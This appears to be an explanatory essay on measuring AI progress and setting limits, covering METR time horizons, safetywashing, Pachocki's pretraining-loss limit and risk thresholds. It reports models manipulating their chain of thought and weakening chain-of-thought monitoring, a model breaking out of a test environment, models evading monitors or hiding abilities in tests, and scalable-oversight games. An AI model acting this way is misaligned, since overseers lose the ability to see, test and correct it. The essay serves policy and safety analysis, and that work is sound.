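METR replaced its old test suite partly because the best models could do nearly all of its tasks. Longer tasks are harder to calibrate because four attempts at a 40-hour task take about a month of expert time, and some attempts will fail. The times for the tasks in METR's new suite that would take people longest are estimates, so they are subject to the timing errors described above.

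Another difficulty is that much important work has no answer a computer can check. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. METR added tasks that require judgment, such as designing new AI evaluations, but its staff found none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR rated recent models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But these are grades in words from a few expert readers, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

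Converting one index into another adds further error. Some forecasters estimate the time horizons of new models from their scores on the Epoch index. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such estimates with the horizons that OpenAI and Google report for real internal work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Part of the gap may come from the conversion and part from the work, which is messier than a benchmark. The internal figures are more relevant to deciding how much research a model could take over, but the benchmark may be a better guide to the risk of cyberattacks, where an exploit either works or doesn't.

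### The same model under different tests

A model's score also depends on the set-up: the instructions and tools that testers give it. Suppose model A scores 60 on a standard set-up and 90 with tools adapted to model A, while model B scores 75 on the standard set-up. B leads when both use the standard set-up, but A's score with adapted tools is higher than B's standard score.

A common set-up makes comparisons between models fairer, while an adapted one comes closer to showing a model's full ability. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* makes a similar complaint about time horizons. METR did not test Claude Code or Codex, the coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI build around their models, although much of the practical improvement during 2025 came from such tools. A limit on a model's score would miss gains from later updates to the tool.

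An average also hides how consistent a model is. Of two models with a 50 per cent success rate, an erratic one might solve every task half the time, while a steady one always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest. If each model tries every task twice, the erratic model succeeds both times on 25 per cent of the tasks and the steady one on 50 per cent. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) uses METR's repeated runs to separate the two cases, which a time-horizon curve cannot do. In the same data, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83 per cent of the sets of repeated runs were all passes or all failures. If the runs had been independent, with the success rates that METR's kind of curve predicts, the figure would have been about 60 per cent. Real models are therefore steadier than a simple reading of the curve suggests. This matters for misuse because an attacker can keep asking an erratic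 model until it succeeds, but gains little by retrying a task that a steady model cannot do.

### Capability scores and safety scores

If capability test scores mostly reflect one main dimension, safety test scores may reflect it too. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) examined this across dozens of models. It used the first principal component of several capability benchmarks as each model's capability score, then calculated how strongly that score correlated with the models' results on various safety benchmarks.

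Scores on many safety benchmarks closely tracked capability, including those on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and ETHICS, which tests moral judgment. A model that knows more and reasons better scores higher on both, even if its developer has done no work on safety. The researchers called presenting such a gain as progress on safety "safetywashing". Other benchmarks correlated weakly or negatively with capability. On WMDP, which measures knowledge that could help someone build weapons, more capable models looked more dangerous because they knew more.

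A safety benchmark that correlates strongly with capability can still be useful. People who rely on a model's medical advice benefit when it stops repeating misconceptions, whatever the cause. But a higher score may only reflect greater capability. If a safety benchmark has a Pearson correlation of 0.8 with capability, capability alone accounts for 64 per cent of the variance in its scores, so a developer that reports a higher score should show that the rise exceeds what a more capable model would have achieved anyway. The correlations also describe the models of 2024, and a developer that trains specifically for a safety benchmark could weaken the link without making its model safer in use.

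Later work has tried to separate the two kinds of score. Some of the same researchers built MASK, the honesty test that xAI used in its release conditions (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025, *The MASK Benchmark*). The test first establishes what a model believes, then checks whether the model contradicts that belief under pressure. Larger models held more accurate beliefs but were not more honest. A test that only counted true answers would have mixed accuracy with honesty and given larger models higher scores.

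Capability relates differently to different safety properties, so reversing the sign of a capability index does not produce a safety score. A model with a higher index may have fewer misconceptions, more knowledge of weapons and the same level of honesty. Developers can still use the index to decide when to look more closely, for instance when a new model scores above one that has already broken out of a test environment.

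## The 2026 proposal to limit pretraining loss

Jakub Pachocki's proposal of 22 November 2026 would have AI developers use pretraining loss to set common limits on how far they develop their models. A capability index needs a steady supply of new benchmarks because leading models soon solve the old ones, but pretraining loss doesn't, because its only task is to predict text and no model does that perfectly.

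### How loss and perplexity work

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text. The result is a base model. In post-training, developers teach it to follow instructions and solve problems, largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Pretraining loss describes only the base model.

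Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester does the same for every token in a text that the model has not trained on, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results:

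*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*<sub>i</sub>

perplexity = e<sup>*L*</sup>

Here *N* is the number of tokens and *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If a text has two tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, the loss is (0.69 + 1.39)/2 = 1.04 and the perplexity is 2.83. This means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens. OpenAI publishes the loss under the name log-perplexity.

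### What Pachocki proposed

Anyone with a good predictor can build a good compressor. A token to which the model assigns probability *p* takes about −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits to store, so a model with a lower loss can compress the same text into a smaller file. Pachocki argues that modern AI techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large dataset. Knowing what a program does helps a model predict its next line, and following an argument helps it predict the conclusion. Training on prediction therefore rewards many skills at once, without anyone having to list the tasks.

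OpenAI measured the loss of its base models on a fixed set of its internal code. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), from the German trade site KIberblick, lists the main values and the abilities Pachocki associates with them. The perplexities follow from the formula.

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Associated abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
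| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | about 0.76 | 2.14 | Solutions to open mathematics problems |
| Expected next window | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Unknown |

Pachocki expects models in the next window to have further transformative abilities, but does not know which, and warns that developers may not be testing for them today. Pachocki proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross the first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, and would then agree on the next limit. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki did not give a value or starting date for the first limit.

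The suggested milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a person or another AI reads the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI could rely on this method less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use, which developers often have to supervise in training, and they have become better at manipulating their own reasoning. Better pretraining also makes them much smarter when they write no reasoning.

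That last point makes loss more than a general gauge of ability, because a falling loss is also some warning that chain-of-thought monitoring will reveal less of what a model is doing. A model that improves by reasoning at greater length leaves a record that a monitor can read, while one that improves through pretraining may need to write down less.

KIberblick lists four weaknesses that Pachocki concedes. Each company measures loss on its own data, so the figures are not comparable. Loss does not show what a model can do in practice. Chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases ability without lowering the loss. Nobody knows how low the loss can go.

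Some of any text is unpredictable, such as an arbitrary name in a program, so loss has a floor above zero, and that floor is unknown. On OpenAI's code, a model that goes from 0.76 to 0.68 has removed half of the avoidable error if the floor is 0.60, but only about a sixth if it is 0.30. Loss has a natural zero, unlike a capability index, but the meaning of a 0.08 drop still depends on the floor.

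Linking loss to particular abilities is also easier afterwards than in advance. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, replying to the chart that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. So the record gives developers reason to expect and look for something new at a loss of 0.69, but it would not help them decide which safeguards to prepare.

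### The tokenizer problem

Developers use different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. GPT-3 had about 50,000 distinct tokens and GPT-4 about 100,000, according to *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. A tokenizer with more distinct tokens usually cuts a text into fewer, longer tokens, each harder to predict.

Suppose one model splits a text into 1,000 tokens and has a loss of 1.0 per token, while another splits it into 1,250 tokens and has a loss of 0.8 per token. Both have a total loss of 1,000 and would compress the text to the same size. If the minimum allowed loss were 0.9 per token, the first model could still improve, but the second would already be below the limit. Structural engineers had a similar problem with the early reliability index, whose value changed when they wrote the same failure condition in a different form.

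The example resembles the real situation. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, David Manheim (2026) objects that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Its models therefore have a lower loss per token and would look closer to any fixed limit. Supporters of the proposal quickly replied that OpenAI had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for tokenizers was not hard. Manheim answered that rivals should not have to explain why a rule needs adjusting to be fair.

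To make the adjustment, all developers test on the same text and divide the total loss by the text's length in bytes, which does not depend on the tokenizer. If the text above is 4,000 bytes long, both models have a loss of 0.25 per byte.

Someone still has to choose the text on which loss is measured. Suppose model A has a loss of 0.20 per byte on code and 0.40 on ordinary prose, while model B has 0.26 and 0.34. On an even mixture, both average 0.30. If four-fifths of the text is code, A averages 0.24 and B 0.276, so A looks more advanced. If four-fifths is prose, A averages 0.36 and B 0.324, so B looks more advanced. The mixture is an aggregation rule, and a company that concentrates on one kind of text has an interest in which mixture is chosen.

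The text also has to stay secret, since a model that has trained on it will predict it too well. OpenAI's private code works for this within the company, but OpenAI can hardly share it with competitors. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think that a reasonable third party could fairly easily assemble a shared dataset. They see a bigger problem if a company switches from next-token prediction to another training objective, such as filling in masked words. Loss per byte is then no longer a natural description of what the model has learned.

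### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan's reply of 4 December came with Anthropic's loss curve. Anthropic measures loss on its own code, so readers can compare the slopes of the two companies' curves but not their levels. Kaplan considers loss useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, and the objections are to using it as a limit.

The most serious problem is that loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), from the Japanese news site oaoage, reproduces Kaplan's figures, which show the loss of four OpenAI models alongside their scores on AECI, Anthropic's capability index.

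| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but only the third-highest score. If developers had agreed on a loss limit of 0.89, they would have had to stop GPT-4.5 but could have gone ahead with o3, which was more capable. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140.

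Loss still seems to rank models reasonably well when their post-training is similar, but poorly when it is not. OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering, but not GPT-4o or GPT-4.5. Of the latter two, the model with the lower loss scores 10 points higher in the table.

Kaplan lists two more drawbacks. Developers can move the number by changing how they structure training or format the evaluation. A limit on pretraining would also push companies that reach it toward improving their models through reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

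Pachocki's September essay gives a reason to share that worry. Pachocki writes that a model that seems well-meaning can, when trained hard on very difficult goals, learn motivated reasoning and bend its good intentions to fit the goal. But much of the benefit of reinforcement learning has so far come through written reasoning, which a monitor can read. Whether the push would be harmful depends largely on how long that reasoning stays readable and honest, and OpenAI itself reports that the reasoning is becoming less reliable.

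Kaplan would combine measures of a model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic also plans to share data with OpenAI and others. Pachocki too asks for "other measurements" alongside perplexity, so the two companies differ mainly on how much weight to give pretraining loss.

Kaplan's measures relate more directly to the danger than loss does, but they are harder to assess. Anthropic and METR could not agree on whether AI had doubled the pace of Anthropic's research, and a model that is good at evading monitors may also be good at hiding that ability in a test. Measuring loss requires no elicitation, since the tester reads the probabilities directly from the base model. Developers could set separate limits on loss and the other measures, but they would then have to negotiate several limits instead of one.

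### The acceleration since early 2026

OpenAI's figures also gave outsiders their first clear view of its progress in pretraining. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend, and METR gives a range of roughly 4 to 10, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) on the Swedish site Techkoll.

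The difference matters for setting a limit. OpenAI would need nearly three years to lower its loss from 0.76 to 0.70 at the old pace, but less than five months at the new one. The new pace is also surprising, because each tenfold increase in training compute normally lowers the loss by less than the previous one did.

One possible cause of the fast pace is that AI now does much of the research, in which case the pace could continue or increase. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Then, around March 2026, close to the bend in METR's chart, two years of research produced results at once in a new base model, code-named Spud. After solving its problems, the company could also use the computing power it had built up in the meantime. gw does not claim to be certain of this explanation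 but thinks any alternative has to improve on it.

The history of OpenAI's models fits this account. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and that steady improvement resumed only with GPT-5.3. If OpenAI was catching up, the loss should fall more slowly once the company has used up the backlog.

Third, the bend may come partly from the measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord raised this concern, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the chart corrects for this. If the new tokens were 5 per cent longer and the model predicted text equally well, the loss per token would rise from 0.91 to about 0.96. That would hide two years of progress at the old pace and make the earlier part of the curve look too flat.

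Anthropic's loss curve helps a little in choosing among these explanations. According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, and that it had kept falling earlier while OpenAI's was nearly flat. An acceleration at a second company, on different data, makes it less likely that OpenAI's is purely a measurement error. Anthropic had not stalled and its acceleration was milder, which fits the catch-up explanation, but AI could still have sped up progress somewhat at both companies. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which would help separate the effect of bigger training runs from that of better methods.

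### Why capability indices show no such bend

If loss tracks general ability, capability indices should have accelerated in early 2026 too, but neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index did. In a note of 5 December, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggest that models also differ in how much they gain from writing more output tokens before they answer. Progress in this skill can raise benchmark scores while the loss barely changes, and both indices allow long outputs. As Techkoll reports, the note presents this as a possible explanation, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its research reports.

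Suppose an index rises by 10 points a year. In the first year, 9 points come from better use of output tokens and 1 from better pretraining. In the second, 3 come from better use of output tokens and 7 from better pretraining. The index rises at the same rate in both years, even though pretraining loss falls much faster in the second.

The indices accelerated earlier, when OpenAI's loss was almost flat. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024, when the best score began to grow 90 per cent faster, roughly when reasoning models appeared. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist breaks the trend down by company and attributes the 2024 acceleration to OpenAI's models, with a similar one for Anthropic's models only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that both came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which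 Anthropic adopted later.

Pretraining loss and an index can each warn a regulator about only one source of progress. Watching the loss alone would have missed the arrival of reasoning models, probably the most important advance of those years. The 2026 change in pretraining, which weakens chain-of-thought monitoring the most, would have gone unnoticed by a regulator who watched only an index.

### Gaming the limit

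The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, gave the proposal qualified support on 2 December. Larsen and colleagues analysed a simple version, in which companies would not train models with a lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They judged that it would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing down.

One of their worries is that a company could game the limit. A very capable model could do almost all its work without the letter Z. If it gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, because the loss on a token grows without limit as its probability approaches zero. An auditor would notice such a crude trick, but a company could be more subtle. Suppose a model with a loss of 0.70 learns to give a probability of one in a million to 1 per cent of the tokens that actually occur. Each of those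 tokens now has a loss of 13.8, and the average loss rises to about 0.83. The model would appear to have fallen behind several of its predecessors while losing little that its users care about.

Developers have so far wanted a low loss, which is difficult and expensive to achieve, but a limit would make them want a high one, which is easy. Zach Stein-Perlman made the same complaint in a comment on Manheim's post, saying that a company could surely raise its model's perplexity with little harm to the abilities it values. Manheim agreed that a company could easily sabotage its model's performance on a given dataset, but thought the loss of a base model was harder to game than most plausible alternatives.

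Larsen and colleagues would have auditors read the training code and data, and briefly retrain a suspicious model to bring out abilities the company had hidden. Some cases would remain unclear, because a company might change its tokenizer or add unusual data for good technical reasons, and the loss might rise as a side effect. Larsen and colleagues expect auditors to catch the worst abuses and developers to improve the standard over time. Pachocki's post does not say who would judge compliance.

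### Progress that accumulates behind the limit

Their other main worry is that researchers would keep finding better algorithms that the company could not yet use. Suppose a limit holds the loss at 0.76 for a year, during which researchers find improvements that would lower it by 0.10. When the limit ends, the next model could go straight to 0.66, skipping the range from 0.68 to 0.70, where Pachocki expects new abilities to appear and where developers would most want to proceed slowly. Someone could also steal the unused methods and apply them without any limit.

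Nearly every way of slowing AI down has a version of this problem. Larsen and colleagues argue that a delay does net harm only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained, and that developers could avoid a jump by raising the limit gradually. They would support the proposal much more strongly if it also restricted research on pretraining algorithms.

Post-training is a harder problem for the proposal. The proposers find it plausible that further post-training could turn one of today's base models into a superhuman AI researcher. That AI could then probably build still smarter systems despite the limit on pretraining loss. A lasting slowdown would therefore need other limits too, and the proposers think a first shared standard would make those easier to add.

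### A limit on the share of compute

The alternative they prefer also produces a single number. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, published five days before Pachocki's post, propose limiting the share of a company's compute that goes to making AI more capable. Larsen helped write both pieces, so the comparison is not neutral. In Dean and Larsen's example, the limit cuts capabilities research from 66 per cent of compute to 20 per cent, and serving customers then takes 51 per cent.

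A company would log all its computing work in chip-hours, recording who ran each job, on which chips and with what code and data. It would convert hours on different chips into a common unit and sort the jobs by whether they improve capabilities. Customer use would count towards capabilities if the company later trained on it. The company would publish each category's share of the total, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classed as unrelated to capabilities. An outside auditor would verify the figures.

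Dean and Larsen do not think the basic procedure is robust enough against a company that wants to cheat, because the company could run experiments on computers outside the log or misclassify research as safety work. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6 per cent with further measures. If that means 6 percentage points of total compute, a company reporting 20 per cent might be using 26, which is still far below 66.

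A limit on loss applies to a finished base model, however the company produced it, while a limit on the compute share applies to the research itself, including experiments with reinforcement learning and new algorithms. The compute limit therefore covers post-training and leaves fewer unused discoveries. It also has no tokenizer problem, and a company cannot comply with it by making a good model look worse. However, the company would accumulate computing power instead, which it could switch back to research as soon as the limit ended.

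Limiting the share of compute spent on research also doesn't limit the total. Going from 66 to 20 per cent cuts research compute by a factor of 3.3, but a company that triples its computing power every year would be back at the old amount in about 13 months. A limit on compute also doesn't account for gains in efficiency. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, considers perplexity a much better basis for a limit than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. If AI researchers learn to get three times as much from each chip-hour, a company can stay at 20 per cent and move almost as fast as before. Its loss would reflect part of that gain, so an auditor enforcing a compute limit would have good reason to track the loss as well.

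## Setting an acceptable probability of AI catastrophe

A risk threshold limits the harm itself rather than a proxy for it, such as compute, pretraining loss or capability. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a limit, in percentage points, on how much an AI system may raise the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage. Regulators would have little need for proxies if they could measure risk accurately, but at present their estimates may be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

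### Arguments for and against a limit on harm

A capability threshold can be too strict if it doesn't account for probability. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues observed that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, and seldom asked how likely that harm was.

A limit on harm also lets companies choose their safeguards. Regulators do not have to prescribe measures that may soon be obsolete, and a company that finds a cheaper way to reduce risk can use it. But regulators have to check each company's estimate of its risk, and they may need to make their own.

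The main argument against risk thresholds is that estimates of the risk are poor. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the worst outcomes are rare or unforeseen. The relevant knowledge is also divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about attackers and weak points in society.

Another objection is that AI, like electricity, has many uses, and its makers cannot be responsible for all of them. Koessler and colleagues reply that courts already face this problem and do not hold people liable for everything they help to cause. A regulator would have to specify which effects count, and might include deaths from an attack but exclude harm to workers who lose their jobs to AI.

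Companies have an incentive to produce low estimates, so regulators could require them to have a different assessor evaluate each step of a biological attack, from the idea to the release. An assessor who sees only one step cannot easily tell which answer would bring the total estimate under the limit.

Koessler and colleagues advise companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. A company would choose a limit on harm, map how an AI model's abilities could lead to that harm, and look for the level of ability at which the harm would exceed the limit. It would then weigh the result against expert judgment and other evidence. A company could also compare an estimate of the harm directly with the limit, but an estimate above the limit would lead to further tests or a report to the board or regulator, not an automatic ban.

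### Choosing the limit

A limit on harm has to specify which events it covers. American rules for rocket launches once allowed a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers: debris, toxic release and blast. Regulators later replaced these with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three combined, nearly the same total. Limits for individual AI companies also have to account for the combined risk. If ten companies each run a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe every year, independently of one another, the combined chance is about 1 per cent a year and 10 per cent over a decade.

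Some hazards, such as cyberattacks, exist without AI. For these, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit the absolute increase in risk that AI causes, since a 5 per cent rise in heart attack deaths kills far more people than a 5 per cent rise in shark attack deaths. The baseline for measuring this increase is harder to choose. If it includes rival models, each company can argue that its own model adds almost no risk, and all of them can use that argument to release dangerous models.

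Other industries offer little guidance on what probability to accept. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable probability ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and country. The definition of a catastrophe is also disputed. Anthropic's first policy gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples. Kasirzadeh (2024) objected in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* that such figures lacked a rigorous justification, and that a company could argue for a higher death threshold to put its system in a lower risk class.

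Schuett, Choi and colleagues surveyed experts on such questions in the autumn of 2024 for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025). They invited 379 people, mostly from an expert network run by the OECD, a group of mainly rich countries, and 166 took part. Respondents rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Statement, shortened | Mean rating |
|---|---|
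| Companies may play down risks to stay within a limit | 1.44 |
| There should be a limit above which risk is unacceptable | 1.25 |
| A lack of reliable estimates makes limits hard to set and apply | 1.23 |
| Different types of harm should have different limits | 1.22 |
| Risk thresholds should inform decisions to release a model | 1.22 |
| Risk thresholds should help set capability thresholds | 0.56 |
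| Exceeding a limit should lead to a strict decision rule | 0.00 |
| There should be a single limit for unacceptable risk | −0.67 |

Respondents wanted a ceiling on risk but leaned against having only one. They supported a middle zone in which companies would keep adding safeguards until the cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The statement proposing a strict rule received an average score of zero. This probably reflects lukewarm views more than two opposed camps, because the statement was not among the five that divided respondents most.

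The survey had no question about whether thresholds are a good idea, and its questions may have implied that they are. Jonas Schuett, its lead author, also co-wrote the paper on risk thresholds, so the two works are not fully independent. Respondents answered before the break-in at Hugging Face and the release of the most recent models.

### How errors multiply

Suppose that groups make 20 attempts a year to carry out a biological attack, each with a 0.001 chance of success, and that a successful attack kills 10,000 people. The expected toll is 20 × 0.001 × 10,000 = 200 deaths a year. If a new AI model raises the chance of success to 0.003, the expected toll rises to 600, so the model adds 400 expected deaths a year.

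The added toll is the number of attempts times the increase in the chance of success times the deaths per success. If each of these three inputs may be wrong by a factor of 5, the product may be wrong by a factor of as much as 5 × 5 × 5 = 125, so the true toll could be anywhere from about 3 to 50,000 deaths. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the combined factor is 5<sup>√3</sup>, or about 16, which still leaves a range of about 25 to 6,500 deaths.

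Suppose a regulator allows a model to add at most 1,000 expected deaths a year. An estimate of 400 is under the limit, but if the true number could be 16 times higher than the estimate, the estimate would have to be below about 62. If it could be 125 times higher, the estimate would have to be below 8. To keep the estimate at 62, the model could raise the chance of success only from 0.001 to about 0.0013.

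No experiment could reliably detect such a small rise, because the usual statistical standards would require about 200,000 attempts with the model and as many without it. Researchers cannot run real attacks, so they have to infer the chance of success from tests of separate steps. A margin large enough to cover the error in that estimate would therefore rule out almost any model that might help an attacker.

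Experience would not settle the matter quickly either, because ten years without a successful attack would be only weak evidence that the model was harmless. The probability of such a decade is 55 per cent if the chance of success is 0.003, and 82 per cent if it is 0.001.

The estimate is more useful for comparisons. The model triples the expected death toll regardless of the number of attempts or the number of deaths per success, because both cancel out of the ratio. Similarly, a company can learn which of two safeguards prevents more of these deaths without knowing the total. Uncertainty about the total matters most when the company compares that total with a fixed limit or a different hazard.

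### A risk model for cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are common, so analysts have more data on them than on biological attacks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. They estimate the yearly loss in dollars by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per success.

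An attack succeeds only if every step does, so small improvements in the chance of success at each step compound. If an attack has five steps, and each has a 50 per cent chance of success given that the earlier ones succeeded, the whole attack has about a 3 per cent chance. Raising the chance at each step to 60 per cent raises the total to about 8 per cent. Errors in the estimates for each step compound in the same way.

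The team first used past attacks to estimate the risk without AI, then linked each input to Cybench or BountyBench, two benchmarks of hacking tasks. For ransomware attacks on small companies, nine security experts estimated how each input would change if attackers had a model that could solve a given task. The experts also gave the lowest and highest values they considered plausible, discussed their answers, and revised them. Each expert had to provide about 50 estimates, and 34 of the 43 people the team approached did not take part.

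Because this took so much work, the team used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for the other eight scenarios. It answered as five imaginary experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values. A simulation then drew thousands of combinations of inputs to produce a range of possible losses for each scenario.

The AI models of autumn 2025 raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimate fell for espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline had. The narrower ranges removed some of the very high values that had pulled up the average.

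The team compared human and simulated experts on the small-company scenario. Their probability estimates differed by 6 per cent on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower. The human answers implied a much larger increase in total risk, in some cases more than ten times as large. A company free to use either method could therefore choose whether its risk estimate was high or low.

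In the human results, a few extreme outcomes pulled the average loss above at least three-quarters of the simulated outcomes. A limit on the average loss could therefore forbid a model that a limit on the median would allow. The average depends largely on these rare cases, which experts know least about.

Some inputs were also only loosely related to the harm. Phishing showed the largest increase from the AI of the time, but neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people. The best model then solved 55 per cent of the Cybench tasks, and models have improved greatly since. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers so that experts could see which inputs they disagree about, which experts can't see from a rating such as "high". The cyber model Anterola and colleagues built in 2026 also uses illustrative inputs, so there is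 still no reliable absolute figure even for the hazard with the most data.

### The Compton constant

In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark and three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed that AI companies calculate a single number, the "Compton constant", for the probability that people lose control of a highly advanced AI, a hazard with no past cases. Tegmark hoped that if several companies arrived at similar figures, governments would find the will to agree on global safety rules.

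The name refers to Arthur Compton, a physicist who worked on the atomic bomb. Some of his colleagues had worried that the first nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere. According to a 1959 article by the writer Pearl Buck, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance had exceeded about three in a million.

Tegmark's team began the calculation in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek, Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025). They modelled oversight as a game between a weaker AI that supervises and a stronger one that tries to get past it, and rated both on the Elo scale used in chess. They also examined chains in which each AI supervises a slightly stronger one. In their examples, oversight succeeded less than 52 per cent of the time when the final system was 400 points stronger than the first supervisor. In chess, a player with a 400-point advantage is expected to score 91 per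 cent.

To get the probability of losing control, analysts must multiply that figure by the chance that the AI tries to escape supervision and by the chance that people cannot recover from a failure. If one analyst puts the chance of an attempt at 1 per cent and another at 50 per cent, their results differ by a factor of 50, however precise the rest of the calculation is. The bomb physicists could calculate how fast burning air would lose heat, but AI researchers have no comparable theory of what a superhuman system would try to do.

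The proposal would still make companies state assumptions they can otherwise leave vague. But two companies can compare their Compton constants only if each specifies a date, a type of system and a set of safeguards. A company could also lower its figure by changing an assumption that nobody can test.

### Whether silence about probabilities implies confidence

Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, argue that companies should publish numbers even if they are guesses. Their essay appeared in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligent AI, but it presents only their own views. They reviewed five companies' safety frameworks, in versions up to March 2025. None of the frameworks stated how much risk was acceptable after all safeguards or set out a process for estimating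 probabilities.

Collman and colleagues want companies to estimate the chance that they will fail to foresee a dangerous ability, fail to detect it, or fail to find an adequate safeguard, as well as the risk that remains after all this work. If each failure had an independent 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one would be 27 per cent. A framework that lists known hazards and responds to test results can omit all of these risks. The researchers argue that a company that keeps building stronger models under such a framework is in effect assuming that the omitted risk is small.

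One example is persuasion. In its policy at the time, Anthropic said it did not yet understand the risks of highly persuasive AI well enough to include them in its commitments. Collman and colleagues reply that a low risk estimate would be a good reason to leave out a hazard, but a lack of understanding is not. Their argument is strong because uncertainty about a hazard usually calls for a larger safety margin.

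Their demand for numbers is harder to assess. They cite NASA among the organisations that publish estimates of catastrophic failure, but its managers' figure for the shuttle before the Challenger accident was falsely reassuring. However, Feynman could show how far the managers' figure was from the engineers' only because both groups had given numbers.

No developer seems to have answered the essay directly. Their best reply is that a precise-looking number would imply knowledge they lack, and that a structured argument is more informative. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report takes this approach, dividing the risk from misaligned models into eight claims and rating many of them in words. For example, Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, and "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if the models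 did have such misalignment. The report also lists ways in which the assessment could be wrong.

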